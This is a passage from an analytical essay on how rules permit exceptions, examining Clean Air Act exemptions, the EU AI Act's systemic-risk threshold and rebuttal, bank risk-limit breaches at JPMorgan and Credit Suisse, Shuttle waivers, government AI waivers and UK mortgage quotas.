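The grounds in section 112(i)(4) of the US Clean Air Act look much tighter. Section 112 covers hazardous air pollutants, such as mercury and the carcinogen ethylene oxide, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets emission standards for each industry. The President may exempt a facility for up to two years after determining both that "the technology to implement such standard is not available" and that an exemption is in the interests of national security. The President must report each exemption to Congress, and may extend it by up to two years at a time.

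The provision dates from 1970. *A Free Pass to Polluters*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), reports that no president used the provision in its first 55 years. NRDC, an environmental group that is challenging the exemptions in court, counts seven uses by President Trump in 2025.

In March 2025, the administration invited companies to ask for exemptions. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) reports that an email was enough. Olalde obtained about 3,000 pages of the correspondence through public records requests. Truthout reports that hundreds of companies wrote in, and Olalde found that the White House had approved exemptions for more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico. The EPA said its air quality experts had played no meaningful role in deciding which facilities should get exemptions.

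Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, an August 2026 article by an NRDC lawyer working on the lawsuits, breaks the exemptions down by industry. The table combines its figures with those in the court documents.

| Industry | When exempted | Facilities | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power plants | April and July 2025 | 71 | About a third |
| Chemical plants | July 2025 | 50 | Nearly a quarter |
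| Chemical plants, second round | July 2026 | 20 | Not stated |
| Commercial sterilizers | July 2025 | 40 | Nearly 45% |
| Taconite (iron ore) processing | July 2025 | All | All |
| Copper smelters | October 2025 | 1 | Half (one of two) |
| Coke ovens | November 2025 | 11 | All |

The second round of chemical plants brought the total above 200. These exemptions waived substantial safeguards. NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* cites the EPA's estimate that the 2024 standards for chemical plants would cut cancer risks in nearby communities by 96 percent.

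An outsider can often tell whether a facility has the technology to meet a standard. Just Security notes that some of the exempted coal plants and sterilizers had already reported emissions low enough to comply with the new standards. Other requirements, such as regular checks for leaks, depend more on work practices than on equipment. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would have no significant immediate difficulty complying. About six weeks later, the President determined that the technology for those plants was not available.

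The proclamations do little to resolve these conflicts. Just Security describes them as almost identically worded, each little more than a page of general statements that the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" and that the exemption serves national security. They do not specify which technology is missing at which facility. The article comes from an opponent in the litigation, but anyone can check a proclamation's wording or compare it with the EPA's findings.

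#### The government's defense

Environmental groups have brought five lawsuits against the exemptions, and all five were pending in August 2026. Twelve groups filed the first, which concerned the coal plants, in June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The government set out its position in the chemical plant case in May 2026, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

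It first argues that courts have no power to review these exemptions. The Clean Air Act lists in detail which actions people may challenge in court, and presidential exemptions are not on the list. Congress asked for a report on each exemption, which in the department's view shows that Congress meant to supervise them itself. The plaintiffs point out that another section of the Act expressly bars review of a different presidential decision, and argue that Congress would have done the same here if it had wanted to. The department replies that the other section needed an express bar because courts already review the permits that decision relates to.

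The next argument is that Congress let the President grant an exemption if he "determines" that the technology is unavailable, rather than if it is in fact unavailable. On this reading, even if a court could review the exemption, it could ask only whether the President made the determination, and the proclamation shows that he did.

The department also reads the other terms of the provision broadly. It reads "any stationary source" and "any standard" as allowing the President to exempt a whole industry from a whole set of standards. In its view, the President need not name the missing technology or compile a record of evidence, and "technology" can include production processes and operating techniques. It also sees no real difference between unavailable technology and technology that a plant needs more time to install.

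The last of these readings would let an applicant help create its own ground for an exception. A plant that delays ordering equipment will need more time when the deadline arrives, and under the department's reading it could then qualify as lacking available technology. The President would still have to find a national security interest, but the department considers that finding unreviewable too.

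There is a reasonable case for some presidential discretion. The EPA has to predict what plants will be able to achieve, and the department points out that those predictions may be wrong. It also warns that deciding the case from scratch would require a court to study the whole chemical industry and its links to national security. American courts have often declined to second-guess a president's factual findings when a statute gives him the decision, so the government may well win.

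But if it does, the two conditions will restrain only a president who chooses to respect them. Congress could still object after reading the reports, though it would normally need to pass a new law to reverse an exemption. The applicant would also have a very light burden of proof, since it would only have to persuade the White House by email.

The plaintiffs in the coke oven case call the exemption a pretext for suspending the standards while the EPA reconsiders them, according to the complaint published by Earthjustice, an environmental law organization. The Act allows the EPA to suspend a rule for that reason for only three months. Mother Jones' *Trump is unraveling a hard-won rule to reduce toxic pollution* (2026) reports that when the President exempted another 20 chemical plants in July 2026, the EPA said it would propose a rewrite of the chemical plant standards that autumn. This timing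 fits the plaintiffs' account but doesn't prove it, because an administration that sincerely thought the standards unworkable might also exempt plants first and change the rule later.

The long period without exemptions was weak evidence of how tight the clause was. Its wording was no stricter before 2025, when presidents granted no exemptions, than in the year when one president exempted more than 180 facilities. Anyone who had estimated p from the record in 2024 would have put it close to zero.

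#### A vaguer word with a court behind it

A September 2026 decision about another energy law had the opposite result. In May 2025, the Department of Energy used its emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open past its retirement date. "Emergency" is a vaguer ground than "technology is not available". Even so, three appeals judges unanimously threw out the order, as Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'* reports. One of them, Cornelia Pillard, called the emergency power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", according to Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'*.

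A department issued the order rather than the President, so the decision does not settle the Clean Air Act cases. It does suggest that a vague word that a court can interpret can restrain an official more than a precise phrase that nobody may enforce. But the court's check was slow. The plant had already run for more than a year past its planned closing date, and its owner intended to keep it running until at least mid-November while studying the ruling.

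### The EU's compute threshold and its rebuttal

Article 51 of the European Union's *AI Act* classifies a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many different tasks, as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). Developers of models in this class have extra duties, including testing for dangerous capabilities, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents.

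A developer can estimate the number before training begins. A common approximation is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then multiply the result by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it needs 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training at this scale costs tens of millions of euros.

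It is easy to observe whether a model crosses the threshold, because computing records show roughly how much computation a training run used. But developers can control that amount. The developer in this example could stop at 16 trillion tokens, use 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations and avoid the presumption. Article 51 partly closes this gap by letting the Commission, the EU's executive body, place a model in the class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do so on its own initiative or after a scientific panel alerts it.

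#### From notification to decision

Under the procedure in Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers will often learn this before they cross. The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, explains that they can know early because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance.

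The developer may argue that its model is an exception. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, because of its "specific characteristics", poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition for the class. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are good enough (EY, 2025). If it rejects them, the model stays in the class.

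Article 52, as the EU enacted it in 2024, also lets a developer ask the Commission to reassess a designated model, but no sooner than six months after the designation. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the model in the class, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The text applies this right to models that the Commission designated by decision. It does not mention models that crossed the compute threshold and whose developers failed to rebut the presumption.

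This procedure rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer and leaves the decision to the Commission, which gains nothing commercially from the model. The presumption applies until someone rebuts it, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent. An applicant has to do considerably more than under the Clean Air Act exemptions.

#### What the rebuttal leaves open

The ground is much less definite than the threshold. Article 52 does not list the "specific characteristics" that count or specify how much evidence makes an argument "sufficiently substantiated". Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations inefficiently and produced a model that performs far below the leading ones on tests of dangerous capabilities. The rebuttal seems to be meant for this sort of case. Now suppose the model is as capable as the leading ones, but its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests.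 If refusals counted as a specific characteristic, the developer could use a safeguard to avoid the duties meant to ensure that its safeguards work.

A developer that removes detailed biological weapons research from its training data is a harder case. Creating one's own ground for an exception is normally a warning sign, as when a factory breaks its own filter and increases the risk the limit is meant to control. The developer has also created its own ground, but it may have reduced the risk by doing so. It can be reasonable to reward such a change with an exception if outsiders can verify that the dangerous capability is absent and that users cannot easily restore it.

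The timing makes good evidence harder to produce. Under Article 52, the developer submits its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training has finished or even started. At that point the developer can describe its plans and perhaps the results of smaller models, but it cannot test the finished model. The European Commission could cautiously reject such arguments as premature, or it could accept a forecast, which would weaken the test. Article 52 also sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. In 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluating models with the help of independent experts and for imposing fines, but the stated scope of those rules does not include the rebuttal.

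The meaning of systemic risk may also change, because the European Commission describes it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The threshold is fixed at 10²⁵ operations while the most advanced models keep improving, so a model trained with slightly more than that will tend to fall further behind them. Developers of such models will find it easier to argue that theirs are exceptional. Once most of them can make this argument, the Commission would do better to use its power to update the threshold.

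Outsiders would also find it hard to tell how readily the Commission had accepted rebuttals. The Act requires it to publish a list of the models in the class, but a model whose developer made a successful rebuttal would not be on it, and Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its reasons for accepting one. Other developers could not then learn which characteristics had been enough, and researchers could not calculate p.

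## Who grants exceptions: banks, spaceflight and government use of AI

To rebut the EU's presumption of systemic risk, a developer must persuade the European Commission, which earns nothing from the model. Most requests for exceptions, however, go to someone much closer to the activity. A trading desk usually asks its own bank's managers for permission to exceed a limit, and those managers may share the credit if the trade makes money. They can undercount the risk in good faith, like the approver who took all the credit for a gain and bore only a fifth of the loss.

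Even an approver with no stake in the profits can miss the combined risk when requests arrive one at a time, as with the seven desks in the boom. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021, after their systems had reported large breaches for weeks or months. At both banks, people with the authority to enforce the limits let the breaches continue.

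### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small group of its traders in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The net face value of these contracts grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012.

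The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which had earlier investigated wheat futures, also investigated these losses. Its report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the CIO exceeded its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The CIO breached all five kinds of risk measure it used.

JPMorgan's senior managers paid most attention to value at risk, or VaR, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a fixed period at a stated level of confidence. The bank used a one-day period and a confidence level of roughly 95 percent. If its VaR was $100 million, it expected to lose more than that on about five trading days in every hundred. VaR does not indicate how much more, so the loss on one of those days could be $110 million or $2 billion. Different models can also give very different VaRs for the same positions.

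At JPMorgan, only the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, could raise or waive the bank-wide VaR limit. The CIO had its own VaR limit, which its head, Ina Drew, had to approve. A unit that exceeded a limit had to reduce its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit approved a temporary increase. But Dimon told the subcommittee that a breach was meant to prompt a discussion, not automatically force the bank to sell.

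#### The January exception and the new model

On January 9, 2012, the whole bank's VaR was $123 million, just under its $125 million limit. A week later, the CIO's trades pushed both the bank and the CIO over their limits, and the bank's breach lasted four days. Irvin Goldman, the CIO's new chief risk officer, told Hogan that the traders were taking offsetting positions. "Most importantly," he added, a new model would soon reduce the CIO's measured VaR by 44 percent.

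On January 23, the bank's risk reporting group asked Dimon and Hogan to raise the bankwide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, when it expected the new model to be ready. Both replied, "I approve." Dimon later said he could not remember the details and could normally make such a decision in seconds by relying on his risk staff. Drew raised the CIO's own limit from $95 million to $105 million, and the CIO exceeded that too within four days.

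The bank approved the new model on January 30. The model cut the CIO's measured VaR from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not sold anything to reduce it.

The formal exception was fairly well bounded. It raised the bankwide limit by 12 percent for eight days, and two senior people had to sign it. The new model loosened the CIO's limit far more. Someone had recommended lowering that limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million. Since the new model had halved the measured risk, the $95 million limit now allowed positions that would have measured about $190 million under the old model. On April 6, the CIO's VaR was $68 million under the new model but would have been $192 million under the old one, well above the limit for the entire bank.

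The bank had a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new one, said the bank's losses had not exceeded its VaR on any day in the previous year. With an accurate model, they should have exceeded it on 12 or 13 days. If each day's result was independent, the chance of seeing no such days was less than one in 100,000. The old model therefore probably overstated the risk of the positions the bank held that year, but this did not show that it overstated the risk of a portfolio that was about to triple.

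The bank had less reason to trust the new model because of how it was developed. Hagan worked with the CIO's traders and had never designed a VaR model before. He told the subcommittee that he felt a lot of pressure from the manager who oversaw the portfolio. The bank's model reviewers found operational and mathematical problems, and the CIO never completed the plans to fix them. In May, the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one.

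#### A breach that nobody approved or stopped

The CIO also set a $5 million limit on how much its portfolio's value could change if credit spreads widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. A credit spread is the extra interest that investors demand for lending to a riskier borrower. The CIO's exposure was about $11 million on January 25 and almost $19 million on February 9. By mid-April, the exposure was nearly twelve times the limit, and the breach had lasted 71 days.

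When Goldman told Drew in February that the CIO would need a one-off increase, she answered, "I have no memory of this limit," and called it outdated. Two of the CIO's risk officers started drafting the request, and one sent the draft to Bruno Iksil, the trader whose strategy had caused the breach, to check that he agreed with it. On March 1, the bank's central risk managers asked the two people responsible for the limit to approve a temporary increase. Neither did, and the breach continued. This left the traders with more freedom than an approved increase would have given them, because the increase would have had a maximum and an end date.

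The risk officers had a valid objection to this measure, which assumed that all credit spreads move by the same amount. The spreads of risky companies usually move more than those of safe ones. But JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version that corrected for this, and the CIO produced its own corrected figures in April, two days before JPMorgan had to discuss its results with investors.

Drew took a different limit more seriously. The day after the portfolio breached it in March, she ordered the traders to stop trading. She did not make them reduce their positions, but her order shows that someone in the CIO could stop the portfolio from growing whenever they chose.

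#### Whom the risk officers worked for

Peter Weiland was the CIO's most senior risk officer before Goldman's appointment. Drew had hired him, and he and her top traders all reported to her. In 2009, under pressure from regulators, the bank changed his main reporting line to its central risk department. When the subcommittee asked whether this had made a practical difference, he said, "Not really." He saw his job as describing risks and left it to Drew to enforce the limits. Goldman had also worked for Drew, had never held a risk management job at the bank, and now reported to both her and Hogan.

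Few people outside the CIO saw all the breaches together. The CIO's own risk committee met three times in 2011 and not again until March 28, 2012. Its members normally all came from the CIO. Drew, Goldman and Hogan attended a meeting of the board's risk committee on March 20, but the directors did not hear about the breaches or the mounting losses. By early May, an internal list of the CIO's breaches was nine pages long.

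### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse's limits on its client Archegos capped what the bank might lose if Archegos defaulted. Archegos used swaps that paid it when certain shares rose and required it to pay the bank when they fell. The bank bought the shares to offset its side of the swaps and took collateral, called margin, in case Archegos could not pay. If Archegos defaulted after prices fell sharply, the bank would have to sell the shares at a loss, and the margin might not cover it.

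One limit applied to "potential exposure", the bank's estimated loss from a default, excluding the most extreme 5 percent of cases. According to Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's board, this limit was $20 million. Archegos's potential exposure was more than ten times that in April 2020 and just under $530 million in August. A separate limit of $250 million applied to the loss the bank would suffer in a severe market crash. That exposure reached $828 million in July.

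Over the next seven months, the bank loosened the limits or the way it measured exposure against them four times:

| Change | When | Who asked for it | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a milder stress test, "Bad Week", instead of "Severe Equity Crash" | September 2020 | Prime Services, the business that dealt with Archegos | Risk department |
| Temporarily raise the stress limit of a UK subsidiary | Autumn 2020 | Prime Services and the credit risk team | Senior UK risk officer |
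| Raise Archegos's potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million | January to February 2021 | Credit risk team | Investment bank's chief risk officer |
| Raise Archegos's stress limit from $250 million to $500 million | Early 2021 | Credit risk team | Credit risk team |

Even under the milder test, Archegos's exposure was at first nearly twice the limit. The senior UK risk officer approved the temporary increase without comment. The bank then moved the swaps to another UK subsidiary, partly because it was winding down the first. The new subsidiary had a higher stress limit of $800 million, but Archegos immediately pushed it over that limit too.

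The increase to $50 million is the hardest to defend because the credit risk team had just downgraded Archegos to a rating for which the bank's guidance allowed no more than $10 million. The exception gave Archegos five times that maximum.

The people who asked for these changes had reasons. Archegos held shares in large companies and had never missed a margin call, and the bank had the right to end the swaps on any day or ask for more collateral. But Prime Services appears to have had no intention of using those rights, for fear of losing the client. An approver who counted those rights as protection was therefore depending on Prime Services to use them.

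#### Independence without resistance

Prime Services had its own risk unit. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) describes it as a first-line function, meaning that it belonged to the business it monitored. In 2020, the bank put the unit under a manager who had spent several years covering Archegos in sales and marketing. A credit analyst complained that "a salesperson learning the role" was running it.

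The credit risk team was independent of Prime Services, but it also argued for exceptions. It supported the temporary increase, warning that a sudden demand for more margin could do "irreversible damage to the client relationship." Some of its junior staff objected to how little margin Archegos was posting, but more senior colleagues did not back them with any urgency. A separate reporting line doesn't guarantee that a risk officer will put the limit ahead of the business's wish to keep a client.

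Credit Suisse had also created a committee that could look at a client's whole relationship with the bank. In March 2020, a hedge fund called Malachite defaulted and cost the bank $214 million, although it had brought in only $6.9 million of revenue as a client. The new committee was supposed to find other clients whose risk was large compared with their revenue to the bank. It discussed Archegos at its first meeting in September 2020, but set no deadline for ending the breaches and did not return to the subject for nearly six months.

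On March 8, 2021, the committee learned that Archegos had $20 billion of positions in the swap business, four times as much as the next-largest client. It told Prime Services to move Archegos to a system in which margin would rise with risk. If the talks made no progress by the middle of the following week, Prime Services was to ask for another $250 million. The bank's proposal for the new system would have required about $1.3 billion on the first day.

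Archegos repeatedly cancelled calls about the proposal. Meanwhile, between March 11 and 19, the bank returned $2.4 billion of excess collateral at Archegos's request. Prime Services' risk unit and the credit risk team both approved this. Archegos defaulted on March 26. "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," chief executive Thomas Gottstein told reporters, according to Fortune (2021).

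Some of the staff's doubts were understandable. The bank had changed its method for calculating potential exposure in January 2020, and employees had stopped trusting the results. Archegos also probably hid the full extent of its positions from the bank. But the stress test used a different calculation and also showed large breaches, so distrust of the potential exposure figures doesn't explain why staff tolerated breaches on both measures.

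The bank's board commissioned the investigation, which is a reason to look for gaps in it. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a commentary on Risk.net, points out that Paul, Weiss did not discuss the US requirement that the swap business's board or chief executive review quarterly reports on its risk exposure. The investigation therefore gives a better account of the managers who handled Archegos than of those who should have supervised them.

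Credit Suisse punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, BNN Bloomberg reports. That was a little over 1 percent of the bank's loss. Losing a job is serious, but the penalties came after the default, while the pressure to keep the client had been there every day for years.

### What US guidelines require

In 2014, the OCC issued guidelines on risk management at large banks, published as Appendix D to 12 CFR Part 30. In the 2023 edition, they applied mainly to insured national banks and federal savings associations with at least $50 billion in assets. Under the guidelines, such a bank should identify breaches of its risk limits, sort them by severity, and have rules for when to inform its board and the regulator. It should also describe in writing how it has resolved or plans to resolve each breach. The consequences should reflect how large and how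 frequent the breaches are, and whether they recur.

The guidelines also address the conflict in Weiland's job. The board or its risk committee must approve the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk executive, who must have unrestricted access to the board. No executive from a unit that earns revenue may oversee the independent risk department. That department should tell the board about material risks, including its significant disagreements with the chief executive.

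Under these guidelines, Drew could not have supervised the CIO's independent risk officer. JPMorgan's directors should also have heard about the breaches, because the risk department must report to them at least quarterly on compliance with the bank's concentration limits and overall risk appetite. A breach of one unit's limit must be reported to the board only if it is severe enough under the bank's protocols.

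The guidelines are weaker on exceptions because they do not specify who may approve a temporary increase, how large it may be or how long it may last. They would not have stopped Dimon and Hogan from raising the VaR limit. A bank must explain how it will resolve a breach, but it can choose the method and the date. In its January 20 notice to senior managers, JPMorgan explained that it would resolve the VaR breach mainly by using the new model.

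The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that regulators investigate new models that substantially lower measured risk. Such an investigation would have helped in JPMorgan's case. The bank had sent the OCC copies of its emails about the proposed model, but the OCC asked no questions about the model when the bank approved it.

Credit Suisse's experience also suggests that an approver who is independent enough to refuse an exception may still have no reason to. Its credit risk team already had the kind of separation from the business that the guidelines ask for, and it still agreed to one exception after another. The guidelines' provision on consequences is probably more useful for giving approvers a reason to refuse. If a 71-day breach had automatically reduced the pay of both the traders and the managers who tolerated it, they would have had more reason to decide whether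 the limit was wrong or the position too large.

### Waivers on the Space Shuttle

NASA's managers had a launch schedule at stake rather than trading profits. The Space Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Each joint had a primary ring and a backup. On the Shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas eroded a primary ring. NASA later concluded that it could not rely on the backup ring, and in 1983 it waived its own requirement for a backup so that the Shuttle could keep flying.

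After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through a primary ring in a nozzle joint and damaged the secondary ring. NASA placed a launch constraint on the boosters, which meant the Shuttle should not fly until someone had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, then waived the constraint for one flight after another. On January 28, 1986, a booster joint failed on the Shuttle Challenger, and all seven people on board died.

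The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, reported in 1986 that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know the recent history of problems with the seals. NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers. Mulloy was responsible for delivering boosters that were ready to fly, and he could also waive the constraint against launching them. His superiors could see that a booster had passed its reviews without learning that it had needed a waiver to pass.

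A run of successful flights made the waivers look better justified than they were. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. Challenger was lost on the program's twenty-fifth flight. Even if the engineers were right, the first 24 flights had a 79 percent chance of all returning safely, so their success was weak evidence for the managers' figure.

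#### How a deviation becomes normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. When engineers found damage to a seal, they investigated it, explained it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. They judged the next case of damage against that conclusion, so slightly worse erosion seemed like a small change from what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She argued that the waivers contributed to the problem even though they followed NASA's procedures, because each one turned an unexpected result into an official precedent.

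This is the ratchet described earlier, except that no one has to ask for a higher limit. It also explains why honest, technically competent people might approve a series of bad exceptions.

But some people never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failed seal could kill the crew. The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying in the cold forecast for the morning. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the recommendation. Vaughan's theory is persuasive about the years of gradual acceptance, but it does less to excuse managers who were warned directly. The Rogers Commission put more weight on schedule pressure and on bad news that never reached top officials.

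#### Taking waivers away from the program

On February 1, 2003, the Shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The design requirements prohibited foam from coming off and hitting the Shuttle, but this had happened on many flights, and NASA had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also found that most of the Shuttle's most critical items were flying under waivers, many of which NASA had not reviewed for years. The large number of waivers doesn't by itself prove that managers were careless, because some parts of a spacecraft cannot have a backup, and a rule that requires one will always produce exceptions. But an old waiver may rest on assumptions that later flights have disproved, and nobody will notice unless someone has to review the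 waiver.

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers of technical standards. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the program's schedule or costs. This would address both weaknesses in Mulloy's position, because the approver would not need the launch to happen on time and would see every waiver instead of only those for one component. However, the authority would know less about each part than the people who build it, so it would still depend on them to report problems honestly.

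### Waivers for government AI

US civilian agencies have divided these responsibilities differently. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency must, for example, test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects and arrange for human oversight.

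An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The agency must track its waivers centrally, report them to OMB and publish a summary.

The record is better than anything Credit Suisse's committee had, because one official can see all of an agency's waivers and outsiders can learn that they exist. The choice of approver is less reassuring, because the memorandum also makes chief AI officers responsible for promoting AI within their agencies. An officer may therefore have to decide whether to waive a safeguard that is delaying a project the officer supports. The ground about critical operations makes such a decision harder to check, since "unacceptable" is as open to argument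 as "extenuating" in the Texas rule. AI companies face a similar conflict when their leaders both want to release a model and have the final say on its safeguards, even if they take advice from an internal group, as OpenAI's do.

A count of published waivers would also exclude any system that an agency had decided wasn't high-impact, just as a count of approvals under Regulation XX excludes acquisitions outside the regulation's definition.

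The Defense Department leaves exceptions to a much more senior official. Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

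The Deputy Secretary, the department's second most senior official, is less likely than a project manager to be attached to one weapon, and can compare requests from all the armed services. But the Deputy Secretary is also responsible for getting weapons to the forces that need them, and "urgent military need" is a matter of judgment. Secrecy makes that judgment hard for outsiders to check. The directive does keep one safeguard in place, since the Deputy Secretary cannot waive the legal review of the weapon even when the need is urgent.

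## Bounding an exception by size, number, time and price

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a military need is urgent, but they can count how many waivers are in force and how long each has lasted. A limit on the number or length of exceptions therefore restrains even a careless approver. The limit works only if it restricts whatever makes the exception dangerous. A ten-day maximum gives little protection against a loss that can happen overnight, and a limit on the number of exceptions doesn't prevent a single enormous one.

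### A quota for large mortgages

In June 2014 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole financial system, recommended limiting mortgages that are large compared with the borrower's income. Someone who earns £40,000 and borrows £180,000 has a loan-to-income ratio of 4.5. Lenders could still make loans at or above that ratio, but these could be no more than 15 percent of their new mortgages. According to the PRA's *High loan to income lending* (2026), the FPC feared that households with too much debt would cut their spending sharply after a shock and destabilize the economy.

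Under this quota, a lender that made 10,000 mortgages a year could make 1,500 at or above the ratio. It didn't have to ask permission for each one or show that the borrower's case was special. It gained nothing by exaggerating the need for an exception, because its allowance was 1,500 loans whatever its reasons. The lender also had to choose among borrowers, though it might choose the most profitable loans over the safest ones.

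The quota limits the number of loans above the ratio but not how far each one exceeds it. If the lender's 1,500 borrowers all earn £40,000, lending each of them six times their income instead of 4.5 times adds £90 million of debt without using any more of the quota. Lenders must separately check that borrowers can afford their loans, and this check restrains the largest ones.

Most lenders stayed below 15 percent to avoid breaching the limit by accident. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England Releases Updates on Financial Stability, Mortgage Rules, Public Engagement* (2025) reports that the share of high-ratio loans across the market had risen to 9.7 percent by the first quarter of 2025. At that rate, the lender in the example would make 970 such loans, 530 fewer than the limit allows.

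#### From each lender to the whole market

In July 2025 the FPC recommended letting individual lenders exceed 15 percent as long as the market as a whole stayed consistent with that limit. While the PRA reviewed the rule, it offered lenders a way to set aside the old limit. Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026) reports that the permanent change took effect on October 28, 2026.

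The change lets a single lender make far more high-ratio loans. Suppose the market consists of ten lenders that each make 10,000 mortgages a year. A 15 percent limit on the whole market then allows 15,000 high-ratio loans. If nine lenders stay at 9.7 percent, they make 8,730 of these loans, so the tenth could make 6,270, or about 63 percent of its own mortgages, before the market reached the limit.

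There is a good case for measuring the whole market. The FPC wanted to limit household debt because of its effect on the economy, and that effect depends mainly on how much households owe, whichever bank lent the money. Some lenders have little interest in high-ratio loans, while others had to turn away creditworthy borrowers. Many of those borrowers are buying their first home. First-time buyers took out 54 percent of high-ratio loans in the second quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 44 percent of all mortgages since the policy began.

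The main argument against the change is that no lender controls the market's share. A lender could comply with the old quota by counting its own loans, but now whether its next hundred loans are excessive depends on what its competitors do. Each lender also keeps all the profit from its own high-ratio loans, while every lender above 15 percent has to cut back if the market's share rises too far. And a lender with 63 percent of its new loans at high ratios could suffer badly in a recession even if the market average looked safe. The PRA relies on lenders' own risk limits, oversight by their boards and other banking rules to prevent that.

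#### How the market gets back to 15 percent

Under the regulators' April 2026 proposal, if the market's share rises too far, they could tell every lender above 15 percent to cut its excess over that level by the same fraction each quarter. They did not fix the fraction in advance but gave one fifth as an example. At that rate, a lender at 30 percent would have to drop to 27 percent in the first quarter, 24.6 percent in the second and about 21 percent after a year. It would take 13 quarters to get within one percentage point of 15 percent.

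The market could recover faster than that. Suppose five equal-sized lenders are at 30 percent and five are at 6 percent, which puts the market at 18 percent. Three quarterly cuts would bring it down to about 14 percent if the lenders at 6 percent stayed there. But they are free to rise to 15 percent, and if all five did so during the first quarter, the market would rise to 21 percent despite the cuts. The PRA is right that repeated cuts would eventually bring the market back whatever the other lenders did, but in this extreme case it would take ten quarters to get within one point of the limit.

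The PRA expects the data to take three quarters to reflect a reduction accurately, because months can pass between a mortgage offer and the completed loan, and lenders would not have to withdraw offers they had already made. The proposal measured each quarter separately because an average of the last four would still include loans from before the cuts. Landlord Knowledge reports that the final policy instead uses a rolling four-quarter measure, which would make the most recent changes harder to see.

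Cuts by equal fractions favor lenders that expand early. A lender at 40 percent would still be at 35 percent after the first cut, while the regulators would expect a lender at 14 percent not to go above 15. A lender that thinks cuts are likely therefore has a reason to make more high-ratio loans before they begin. The regulators could also decide not to order cuts if they thought the market would be above 15 percent for only one quarter. This avoids disrupting lenders over a brief rise, but each lender's limit, which had been firm, now depends on a forecast.

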